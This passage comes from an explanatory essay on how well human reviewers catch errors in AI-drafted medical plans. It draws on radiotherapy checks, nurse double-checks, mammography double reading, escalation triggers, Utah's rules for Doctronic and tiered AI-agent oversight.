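Experiments could also underrate reviewers, who may take less care when their decisions can't harm anyone. A 2021 radiotherapy study by McIntosh and colleagues suggests that doctors decide differently when their decision affects a real patient. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021) reports that the team asked oncologists in Toronto to compare two radiation plans for the same man with prostate cancer. A machine-learning algorithm had designed one and a radiation therapist the other, and the oncologists did not know which was which.

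The study covered 100 patients, and the oncologists considered 89% of the AI's plans clinically acceptable. They preferred the AI's plan 83% of the time for patients who had already finished treatment, but 61% of the time for patients about to start treatment, who would receive the plan the oncologist chose. Hospital Healthcare reports a *p*-value of 0.02 for the drop, so chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in 50.

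McIntosh and colleagues could not fully explain the change. Open distrust of AI is an unlikely reason, since the oncologists did not know which plan the AI had made. They may have looked harder at both plans and found drawbacks in the AI's that they had previously overlooked, or they may have preferred plans that looked familiar. More careful checking would raise the catch rate, and a preference for the familiar would raise the false-correction rate. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody established which plan in each pair was better.

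The algorithm is no longer in use, but the hospital's experience with it is still relevant. The software took about six months to build, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. By the time of the announcement, the hospital was using AI plans for most of its prostate patients.

Clinicians can miss errors even when they are treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of computer readings of electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. When the computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. That implies clinicians caught about 75% of the errors, which is respectable, but they could check the tracing itself.

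### Why approval rates cannot measure catching

Most services will have no planted errors, only a record of how often clinicians approved the AI's plans. A high approval rate is not evidence that the AI is good, nor is a lower one evidence that the reviewers are careful.

Suppose 5% of an AI's plans are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects exactly those and approves the other 95%. A reviewer who rejects one plan in 20 at random, without reading any, also approves 95% but catches only 5% of the wrong plans. The approval rate depends on three unknowns, *q*, *s* and *f*, so none of them can be worked out from that rate alone. The same is true of Doctronic's 91% agreement rate in Utah.

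The g-AMIE trial shows that drafts can differ in quality even when overseers accept them at the same rate. Overseers accepted 93.3% of messages from g-AMIE and the same share from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. But raters judged overall quality favourably in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases and 43.3% of the others.

Asking the reviewers does not solve this. In Biro's study, nearly all of them trusted drafts whose errors most of them had missed.

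Planting known errors in the ordinary queue, as suggested earlier for regulators, would measure a service's catch rate, provided that no planted error can reach a patient. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including omissions, because absurd doses would be easy to catch and would inflate the rate. About 90 planted errors would measure a catch rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points. Measuring a false-correction rate near 2% to within one percentage point would take about 750 plans that experts had already agreed were right.

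## Does a second or third reviewer add safety?

Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of an AI's wrong plans. If a second, equally good reviewer checks the same plans, the pair should miss 40% of 40%, or 16%, and a third should bring that down to about 6%. This calculation is right only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and each works as carefully as they would alone.

### Why two reviewers miss the same plan

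Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of wrong plans that two reviewers miss, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when two equally good reviewers miss exactly the same plans. The share of wrong plans that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation between their misses | Both miss |
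|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| 40% | 1 | 40% |
| 65% | 0 | 42% |
| 65% | 0.5 | 54% |

If two reviewers each miss 40% of flawed plans and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second misses 70% of the flawed plans that the first missed. The second reviewer is therefore much less useful than one whose misses are independent of the first's.

Reviewers are more likely to miss the same errors when they rely on the same material, as they would if everyone who reviewed the 82-year-old's apixaban renewal saw only the AI's summary. Seeing the first reviewer's verdict can have a similar effect, since a physician who opens a plan marked "approved" has a reason to check it less carefully.

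Some correlation between reviewers' misses would remain even if the reviewers never saw each other's work. Suppose half of an AI's errors are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer misses 40% of errors overall, but 25% get past both, more than the 16% given by multiplying 40% by 40%.

The 65% rows show what could happen if each reviewer relaxes because the other exists, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. Even if their misses are unrelated, two relaxed reviewers let through 42% of wrong plans. That is slightly more than one careful reviewer lets through alone, though both reviewers may believe the system has become safer.

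Extra reviewers can also make correct plans wrong. In the earlier example, the AI gets 50 of every 1,000 plans wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong plans but spoils 2% of the correct ones. After one review, 39 plans are wrong. Suppose a second reviewer has the same rates, can change anything the first has done, and catches the first reviewer's errors as readily as the AI's. The number of wrong plans would fall to about 35 if the two reviewers' misses of the AI's errors are unrelated, but rise to about 41 if the correlation between those misses is 0.5. Further tiers of the same kind would not help much, because each new reviewer spoils about 19 correct plans. Even with unrelated misses, the total levels off at about 32.

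### Layers of checking in radiotherapy

None of the studies of AI treatment plans cited here compared one tier of approval with two. Radiotherapy is the closest field with useful measurements, because several professions check each plan. A radiation oncologist prescribes the dose and approves the plan, a medical physicist reviews it before treatment, and radiation therapists make further checks at the machine.

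In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been serious. For those 292 and a sample of 30 minor incidents, the researchers worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. The physicist's review before treatment could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not improve on that.

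The best combination included very different tasks: plan reviews by a physicist and a physician, measurements of the radiation that passes through the patient, films to check the beam's position, and a pause by the therapists before treatment. A second physicist reading the same plan would not have supplied the information from the measurements, the films or the pause.

The 97% is an upper limit, because it counts errors that the checks could have detected if everyone had done them well. *Development and validation of a checklist*, a study of automatically generated radiotherapy plans, cites Ford's 63% and 97% as shares of errors that reviewers did detect. This makes layered review look much more effective than the original data can support.

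Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied 356 potentially severe or critical near misses that arose before the physicist's review. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them. Of those, 125 reached a physicist, and physicists caught 47 (38%). The true catch rate could be lower, because the study included only reported incidents and so left out errors that nobody noticed.

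Chart rounds, where radiation oncologists meet to review one another's treatment plans, are closer to a board that approves AI plans. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, inserted plans with simulated errors at random into a department's weekly rounds. The doctors detected 55% of the clinically significant problems, even though several of them were present each time.

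*Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review* (Chera, Potters and Marks, 2020), an editorial on that study, reports that the doctors spent an average of 75 seconds on each case. They caught 75% of the errors in the first half hour and 25% in the last. The detection rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the next four, as more of the senior doctors learned that a study was under way. The doctors' usual detection rate may therefore have been nearer to 33% than to 55%. However, the researchers had put most of the errors into palliative cases, which the doctors may have thought needed less scrutiny.

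The editorial suggests that residents may have been reluctant to challenge senior doctors and that some people may have attended only as a formality. A hospital could easily reproduce these conditions by giving a weekly board a long list of AI plans that someone has already approved. If nine of the board's ten members wait for the most senior person to speak, the board does not provide ten independent reviews.

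Chera and colleagues want peers to review a case before anyone designs the radiation plan. At Northwell Health, a New York health system where one of them works, daily meetings reviewed nearly 12,000 cases over five years, and 28% needed a change before planning. We can't tell from this figure how many errors the meetings missed or whether every change helped. But early review makes sense for AI plans too, because a second clinician could settle the aim and limits of treatment before the AI drafts a plan that they might simply agree with.

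#### Reviewing automated plans

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a second tier of review for AI plans. Software outlined the organs and designed radiation plans for 20 patients with prostate cancer. In five cases, the researchers had deliberately entered a wrong dose, a wrong safety margin around the target, or both. Five physicists separately reviewed all the plans, with instructions to assume that a physician had already reviewed them.

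The five physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and did not query any correct ones. They did much worse on margins. Two never commented on margins and missed every error. The other three caught every error but also flagged between 37% and 87% of the correct cases, partly because margins are hard to measure by hand. Adding the words "NonStandardMargin" to the labels of some plans made no difference.

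If 40% of the physicists in a large department never checked margins, 84% of randomly chosen pairs would include at least one who did. A second physicist would catch many margin errors that the first missed, but on these figures the pair would also query most of the correct plans. The researchers' suggestions, such as default margins and alerts when someone changes them, would probably be a better use of the money.

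The study is partly applicable here because the plans were automated and the reviewers believed they were a second line of defence. However, the planted errors came from the person entering the data rather than from the AI. The study also had no group of physicists who believed they were the only reviewers, so it cannot show whether expecting an earlier review made anyone less careful.

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* describes a blind spot shared by reviewers from one profession. In that test of automated radiotherapy software, none of the physicists reviewing the outlined organs noticed that slices were missing from the CT scans. At a different step, four of five radiation therapists caught and dealt with every planted fault in a set of scans. The fifth described all the faults aloud but got distracted and approved the scans anyway, so a service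 also has to make sure that noticing an error leads to stopping the plan.

### When two nurses check a drug

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Nurses have followed this policy for decades, but Koyama and colleagues (2020) found only 13 studies that measured its effect on errors or how often nurses complied. They rated three as good, and none measured harm to patients.

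Three of the 13 were randomised trials. The largest covered 129,234 doses on geriatric wards in Australia. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one checked and 2.12 when two did, a reduction of 29%. Some of the counts depended on voluntary incident reports, and error rates fell on all the wards during the trial. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the researchers who ran the trial doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

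A trial of insulin injections also found fewer errors with double-checking, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between individual nurses. They also measured errors differently in the two groups, using anonymous self-reports for double-checked doses and medical records for the others. Nurses probably reported fewer errors than a records search would have found, which would make double-checking look better than it was.

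The third trial planted errors in a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Single-checking caught a wrong dose 9% of the time, and double-checking caught it 33% of the time. For a wrong drug, the rates were 54% and 100%. These are large improvements, but two nurses who each catch 9% of wrong doses should together catch only about 17% if their misses are unrelated. Some of the extra catches could be luck, since the trial was small. Another likely reason is that the double-checked drug was insulin and the single-checked drug was midazolam, a sedative. Nurses may be more careful with insulin under either policy.

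In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose looked for errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did some form of complete double-check for 93.5% of these.

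Only 36 of the 3,563 checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the check was what the researchers call "primed", meaning one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, for example by stating the answer before the colleague worked it out. Where policy required double-checking, the researchers found no clear link between a double-check and fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes.

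When nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, the odds of an error were 29% lower, and the errors that did occur tended to be less serious. A nurse who asks for help may have a specific doubt, which gives the colleague a reason to look properly. But nobody assigned these checks at random, so another possible explanation is that careful nurses asked for more of them.

*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), defends judicious use of independent double checks against Koyama's review. ISMP has a fair point, because 36 independent checks are far too few to show that independent checking fails. But in the hospital study, requiring and recording a second check seldom produced an independent one.

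Double-checks were also incomplete in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, where participants performed a median of one of the seven items. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, attributes poor adherence to interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check isn't necessary. Koyama and colleagues add diffusion of responsibility and junior nurses' reluctance to correct a senior colleague.

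Catch rates from drug rounds do not transfer directly to AI plans, because a nurse mostly checks that the drug in the syringe matches the prescription, whereas a clinician reviewing an AI plan has to judge whether the prescription is right. The reviewers' behaviour is more likely to transfer. A physician who receives a renewal already approved by a nurse practitioner is doing a primed check.

### Adding a more senior doctor

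A service might try to avoid these problems by making its second reviewer more senior. Two randomised trials tested closer senior supervision on real wards, though in both trials the junior doctors could already consult someone senior.

*Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with 22 attending physicians and 1,259 patients on the general medical service of a large teaching hospital. Each attending joined the residents' daily work rounds on already admitted patients during one period, and was available but did not join those rounds during another. The teams made 91.1 errors per 1,000 patient-days when the attending joined rounds and 107.6 when the attending did not. This 15% reduction could easily be due to chance, though a real benefit of that size is still possible.

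When the attending was present, interns, who are in their first year of training, spoke for 55 minutes instead of 64, although the rounds were no shorter. They also felt less efficient and less autonomous. Interns may have mentioned fewer of the problems they noticed, which would offset some of any expertise the attending added. The trial did not test this. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, points out that the programme emphasised residents' autonomy, so the result may not apply to hospitals with a different culture.

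All the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they did not. However, the error rates do not show that care was safer.

Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, compared having a specialist on site all night, a more expensive kind of supervision, with having residents who could phone one. For a year, the researchers randomly assigned weeks in one 24-bed unit to one arrangement or the other, and they analyzed 1,598 patients.

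| Result | Specialist on site | Specialist by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Died in intensive care | 154 of 820 (19%) | 139 of 778 (18%) |
| Died in hospital | 203 of 820 (25%) | 177 of 778 (23%) |
| Returned to intensive care within 48 hours | 32 of 602 (5%) | 21 of 630 (3%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and patients did not leave intensive care any sooner when the specialist was there. The researchers also found no benefit for the sickest patients or in the months when the residents were least experienced. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths in either direction. Most of the residents who answered a survey thought the specialists improved care, although fewer than half responded.

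The trial compared a senior doctor who was always present at night with one whom residents consulted when they needed to, and constant presence had no measurable advantage. Residents in the phone group still had to discuss every new admission and critical event with a specialist or a fellow (a doctor training in intensive care) within an hour, so the result doesn't show that specialists are unnecessary at night. On a typical night, the specialists at home took two calls and the fellows another two.

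A senior reviewer may improve safety more where ordinary care is weaker. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study of 49 intensive care units. Night-time specialist staffing was associated with lower mortality in the 22 units where specialists did not routinely care for patients by day, but not in the 27 where they did. Differences between the hospitals could account for that pattern. If the effect is real, a second physician would help more when reviewing the decisions of an overstretched contractor who sees only a summary than those of a family doctor who knows the patient.

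### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening uses a second reviewer on a very large scale. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. This last step, called arbitration, handles false corrections much better than a chain of reviewers who can each change the plan.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 AI plans without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third decides when they disagree. Each reviewer still catches 60% of wrong plans and spoils 2% of right ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. About 61 plans go to the third reviewer. Together, the three miss about 18 of the 50 wrong plans, only slightly fewer than the 20 one reviewer would miss. But they spoil about one right plan instead of 19, because no reviewer can change a plan alone. About 19 plans are wrong at the end, compared with 35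 when two reviewers with unrelated misses work in sequence.

Real reviewers would do worse than this because their mistakes would be somewhat related. Double reading of mammograms also still misses cancers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, readers could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. The rest may have been invisible or not yet present, in which case more readers would not have found them.

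Sweden's MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram needs two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. Half had ordinary double reading. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

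| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's test for being no worse than double reading, but did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. The share of cancers caught rose by a statistically significant amount. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

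Screening in the trial worked at least as well with far fewer second readings by radiologists. For most women, the AI provided the second opinion, and a second radiologist read only the scans most likely to show cancer. This doesn't show that a second radiologist is useless, because the trial had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI, and it can't separate the effect of choosing which scans got two readers from the effect of the AI's help with detection.

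A service that approves AI treatment plans cannot copy this arrangement unchanged. In MASAI, the AI and the radiologist both examined the original mammogram, so each could notice what the other had missed. In a renewal service, the AI writes the plan, and a clinician who reads only the AI's summary cannot check the plan against the original patient data. If the same AI also decided which plans needed a second reviewer, a gap in its data could lead it both to write a wrong plan and to decide against a second review.

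A larger trial, the UK's EDITH, is about to begin. It will involve 700,000 women at 30 screening sites and test whether AI can replace the second human reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

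### Making a second tier worth having

Giving the second reviewer a different task has the best support in these studies, although Ford's figures show only what a mixture of checks could catch. For the apixaban renewal, a pharmacist could stop the wrong dose by phoning the patient's clinic for the latest creatinine result, because the call is a new task and provides new information. The pharmacist would not need to be more senior than the first reviewer.

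Two reviewers with the same task can at least judge the plan separately. The evidence for separate review is less direct. In the children's hospital, primed double-checks showed no clear benefit, and independent ones were too rare to assess. Software could easily hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has recorded their own. It should then show the first reviewer's reasons, which may include something important, such as a nosebleed the patient mentioned on the phone.

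A service can also measure whether its second reviewer adds anything by giving both reviewers the same planted errors. In Doctronic's pilot in Utah, by contrast, the second physician saw only disputed renewals. Suppose two reviewers each miss 36 of 90 planted errors. If their misses are unrelated, about 14 errors should get past both of them. If about 25 do, the correlation between their misses is roughly 0.5, and the service would probably gain more by giving one of them access to the laboratory results than by hiring a third reviewer.

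## Do the right cases get escalated?

A second reviewer can fix only the plans that reach them. The 82-year-old's apixaban renewal did not go straight to a family physician because the AI did not have the creatinine result that should have triggered an escalation. A service can also escalate so many sound plans that physicians stop reading them carefully.

### When escalation is worth the cost

Escalating a plan makes sense when

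*p* × *g* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the plan is wrong, *g* is the added chance that the next tier fixes it, *H* is the harm that fixing it avoids, and *C* is the cost of the review and the delay. *H* and *C* need the same unit. Money is the easiest, although people will disagree about what price to put on a stroke.

The figures below are invented. For apixaban, a wrong dose is assumed to add a 1% chance of a serious bleed or stroke costing $500,000.

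| | Hay fever tablet | Apixaban |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the plan is wrong | 2% | 2% |
| Added chance that a physician fixes it | 50% | 50% |
| Average harm from a wrong plan | $50 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit of escalating | $0.50 | $50 |
| Cost of a short review | $15 | $15 |
| Escalate if the chance of error exceeds | 60% | 0.6% |

On these figures, a physician should see the apixaban plan but not the hay fever plan, even though the AI is equally likely to be wrong about both. But if the apixaban patient has run out of tablets and a two-day wait adds a 0.02% chance of a stroke, the delay costs $100, and escalating does more harm than good. Giving the patient enough tablets to cover the wait removes most of that cost.

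The benefit of escalation also depends on what the next reviewer can find out. If a cardiologist sees only the AI's summary and has a 5% chance of fixing the dose, the expected benefit falls to $5, which is less than the review costs.

This simple rule leaves out the harm done when the next tier wrongly changes a correct plan. If the physician wrongly changes 2% of correct apixaban plans, and each change does as much harm as a missed error, escalating every renewal loses about $98 per plan through wrong changes, almost twice the $50 it gains. The chance of error would have to exceed about 4.4% before escalation paid off. A good trigger therefore has to select plans that are more likely than average to be wrong. If one in five of the selected plans is wrong, the benefit rises to $500 per plan and the loss from wrong changes falls to $80.

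### What each trigger misses

A fixed rule escalates every plan in a category, such as plans that include a certain class of drugs or an irreversible treatment, or plans for patients who are pregnant or over 80. The software checks the plan and the patient's record against a list and escalates any match. The main attraction of such rules is that they don't depend on the AI's confidence. But they miss dangers that nobody thought to list, and they fail when the record is wrong or incomplete. They can also be too broad. A rule for everyone over 80 would catch the 82-year-old's wrong dose, but it would also escalate the plans of the many patients that age whose dose is right.

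Another kind of trigger uses the AI's uncertainty. The model may attach a confidence level to each plan, or the software may run the same case several times and measure how much the answers vary. Plans below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. This works best if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the plans it gives 95% confidence are right. Suppose a calibrated AI writes 900 plans with 99% confidence and 100 with 70% confidence. About 9 of the higher-confidence plans and 30 of the lower-confidence ones will be wrong. Escalating the 100 lower-confidence plans would send about 30 of the 39 errors to a clinician, but the other 9 would reach patients without review.

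The 82-year-old's plan could easily be one of those nine, because all the data available to the AI supports renewing 5 mg. Better calibration would not help this patient, because a model's estimate of its error rate can be accurate even when it has no way to identify which patients have a blood result missing from its data.

A single confidence threshold for every drug would also escalate the wrong cases. On the figures above, an apixaban plan with 95% confidence needs a physician because its 5% chance of error is above the drug's 4.4% cutoff, while a hay fever plan with only 70% confidence doesn't need one.

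A more ambitious method, called learning to defer, trains software to predict when a clinician would do better than the AI. This is closer to the decision rule because it accounts for both whether the AI is likely to be wrong and whether the next tier can help. The training requires cases in which the AI and a clinician both made a decision and somebody later established the right answer. The first phase of Doctronic's pilot supplies both decisions but not the right answer. The predictions also depend on who the clinicians were, so a service that replaced its family physicians with nurse practitioners would have to recheck the predictions.

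Disagreement between two models or two reviewers is also a useful trigger for escalation. It usually means one of them is wrong or the question has no single right answer, and either is a good reason to ask someone else. But it misses every error they share. Xie and colleagues describe how one AI agent's mistake can spread to other agents that build on its output.

Patients and pharmacists can raise concerns that software would have missed. A patient may mention black stools, and a pharmacist may remember that the hospital changed the dose last month, but neither is likely to notice a slow rise in creatinine. They also have to reach someone who can help. Under the agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a patient whose identity or prescription the AI cannot verify gets an email address for technical support. A patient with two days of apixaban left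 needs a prescriber instead, and would have to know to ask for one.

Random audit finds errors that all these triggers miss. Suppose a service escalates 500 plans in a month and releases another 2,000. Physicians find 50 of the escalated plans wrong, but nobody can tell what share of the errors the triggers caught without checking some of the released plans. If an audit of 200 released plans finds 5 wrong, the full 2,000 probably contain about 50 errors, so the triggers caught only about half. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

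Physicians check every renewal in Doctronic's first phase, so it is in effect a complete audit. Based on the rates TechTarget reports, the AI escalated about 75% of the cases that needed a person, if every physician request for more information counts as a missed escalation. The share is about 90% if only renewals that neither physician would approve count as missed. Both figures leave out errors the physicians also could not see, so an auditor needs to open the full record.

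### Utah's rules for riskier drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to several of the drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew. After consulting clinical experts, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed separate rules for these drugs in its May 2026 memorandum.

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the list |
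| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Screening questions before every refill; first fill limited to 30 days; physician visit at about day 90, then physician review twice a year; current laboratory values on file |
| Short, tapering courses of steroids such as prednisone | No automatic renewal |
| Long-term prednisone | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
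| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

The screening questions for blood thinners cover unusual bruising, blood in the stool or urine, coughing up blood, and signs of bleeding in the brain. They also ask about recent or planned procedures and whether the patient has recently started aspirin or a similar painkiller. A "yes" to any question sends the request to a physician.

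The 82-year-old could truthfully answer "no" to every question, because a raised creatinine may not cause bleeding before the next refill. The requirement for current laboratory values is more useful, but a person or software still has to compare them with the label. The memorandum does not define "current", so a service might accept a normal result from three months earlier. The scheduled visits could eventually catch the wrong dose, but if the creatinine rose just after one visit, the next might be almost six months away.

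These rules could also produce many needless escalations. People on blood thinners often bruise easily, so a service that escalated every bruise to a physician might find few wrong doses. The office could test this by recording which question caused each escalation and how often the physician then changed the plan.

The specific rules fit awkwardly with the rest of the memorandum. The office recommends encouraging patients to share their health records but not requiring them to, partly because the list of about 190 drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the office also wants blood tests for apixaban and chlorthalidone, which are on the list. Patients on these drugs who decline to share their records would have to supply the results some other way. That seems right for apixaban, because the possible harm justifies the extra trouble.

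Removing flecainide makes sense if even a small chance of error is unacceptable and the service cannot reliably reduce it. But patients who were stable on the drug must now find another prescriber.

### AI agents that escalate to one another

Human reviewers are expensive, so some researchers have tried to automate the lower tiers. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a system of AI agents modelled on the hierarchy of nurse, physician and specialist. The agents are general-purpose language models instructed to play medical roles.

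One model lists the experts a case needs, such as a pharmacist, an internist and a medical ethicist. Another assigns each expert to tier 1 (initial screening), tier 2 (specialist review) or tier 3 (expert consultation). Each of these expert agents rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical, gives its confidence in that rating and its reasoning, and recommends for or against escalation. Agents in the same tier can discuss the case. If any agent or the tier as a whole favours escalation, agents in the next tier can accept the case or send it back with feedback. They accepted 85% of escalations from tier 1 to tier 2 and 70% of those from tier 2 to tier 3. A final model combines all the opinions, and the system can also request human review.

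The system chooses all its agents at the start. If it assigns no agents to tier 2, a tier 1 agent that flags a concern has nowhere to send the case. A plan that looks routine at first is therefore the hardest to escalate later.

Kim and colleagues report that the system beat other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. These are the results on those four benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time.

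| Test | Tiered agents | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answers to prompts designed to expose medical errors | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on physical and mental health | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Triage choices that match a specified ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Resistance to images designed to provoke unsafe answers | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The gains on the health questions and the images are smaller than the paper's margins of error. The fifth benchmark scores responses to unethical medical requests. The paper describes lower scores as safer but marks higher ones as best, so it is hard to tell how well the tiered agents did on it. None of the tests measured whether the system escalated wrong treatment plans.

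Kim and colleagues also removed agents from each tier in turn, and safety fell most without tier 1, although they measured this on the benchmark with the confusing scale. In another comparison, a system with the strongest models in the lowest tier did almost as well as one with the strongest models everywhere, while putting weaker models first made the system less safe. This conflicts with Zabolotnii and colleagues' advice to use cheap models for sorting and save the best ones for doubtful or risky cases. Their arrangement costs less and spares human reviewers some false alarms, but it relies on the weakest model to identify doubtful cases, and any error that model misses never reaches the better one.

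The final agent was typically more confident when the system flagged a case for human review than when it did not, a result Kim and colleagues call counterintuitive. Most of the answers with confidence above about 90% concerned cases that the system rated as high or critical risk. The result is less surprising given that an agent can be 95% sure that a case is dangerous, which is a good reason to call a doctor. A service that escalated only low-confidence cases would not have sent many of these to a human. But the result does not show that the system flagged the cases it got wrong.

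Six doctors also took part in a study of 20 triage scenarios. They made their own decisions before seeing the system's reasoning, then gave feedback on it. The system got 8 scenarios right without feedback and 12 with it. The feedback corrected four answers and made no right answers wrong. This is encouraging, but if feedback were equally likely to help or harm, four changes would all be improvements about one time in 16. The doctors' own answers were right only 51.8% of the time on average, so the answer key may have been open to dispute.

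The doctors agreed moderately on whether each case had needed human oversight, with a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect. They agreed much less on whether the final recommendation was appropriate, with a score of only 0.26. A service that wants to evaluate its escalation triggers will have the same difficulty, because it needs experts who can agree on which cases should have been escalated.

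### Physicians who watched the AI live

A clinic in Boston let physicians decide when to intervene while the AI was still talking to the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, the Google system behind g-AMIE, with 100 adults who had booked urgent-care appointments. AMIE took each patient's history by text and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A physician watched every conversation through a shared screen.

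The physicians had instructions to stop a conversation if there was an immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, significant distress from talking to the AI, a potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to stop. They never did, but they spoke to the patient on three occasions. One physician checked symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it had described a past operation as upcoming.

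Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, since clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Nobody planted dangerous statements to test whether the supervisors would notice them, so the study does not show how often physicians should have intervened. Brodeur and colleagues did not show AMIE's treatment plans to patients or their treating doctors, so those plans could not cause harm.

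The exclusions show that a fixed rule can miss cases if it relies on booking information. Two patients passed the initial screening because the reason recorded for their appointment differed from what they wanted to discuss. One case involved pregnancy and the other mental health, and the researchers excluded both once the conversations had begun. A service that escalates every pregnant patient would therefore need to ask about pregnancy during the consultation as well as check the booking.

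The study also shows that the next clinician does not always read the information passed on to them. The treating doctors received AMIE's transcript and a summary before each appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, they said they had not had a chance to review either.

### When people ignore alarms or hesitate to call

Hospitals have long used automatic warnings about drug interactions, often with discouraging results. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted about four-fifths of these recommendations. Most overrides were apparently reasonable, but a few needed correcting.

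*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found a similar pattern outside hospital. More than half of older patients on two or more drugs had a combination that set off an alert, but only one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit. In those cases the prescriber had not acted. Clinicians who see ten unnecessary alerts for each useful one learn to dismiss alerts, a habit known as alert fatigue.

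Physicians can catch fewer errors when more plans are escalated if they get no extra time to review them. Suppose a strict rule escalates 100 plans, 30 of them wrong, and a physician catches 80% of the errors, or 24. A looser rule escalates 400 plans, 36 of them wrong. If the physician has less time for each plan and catches only half of the errors, that is 18.

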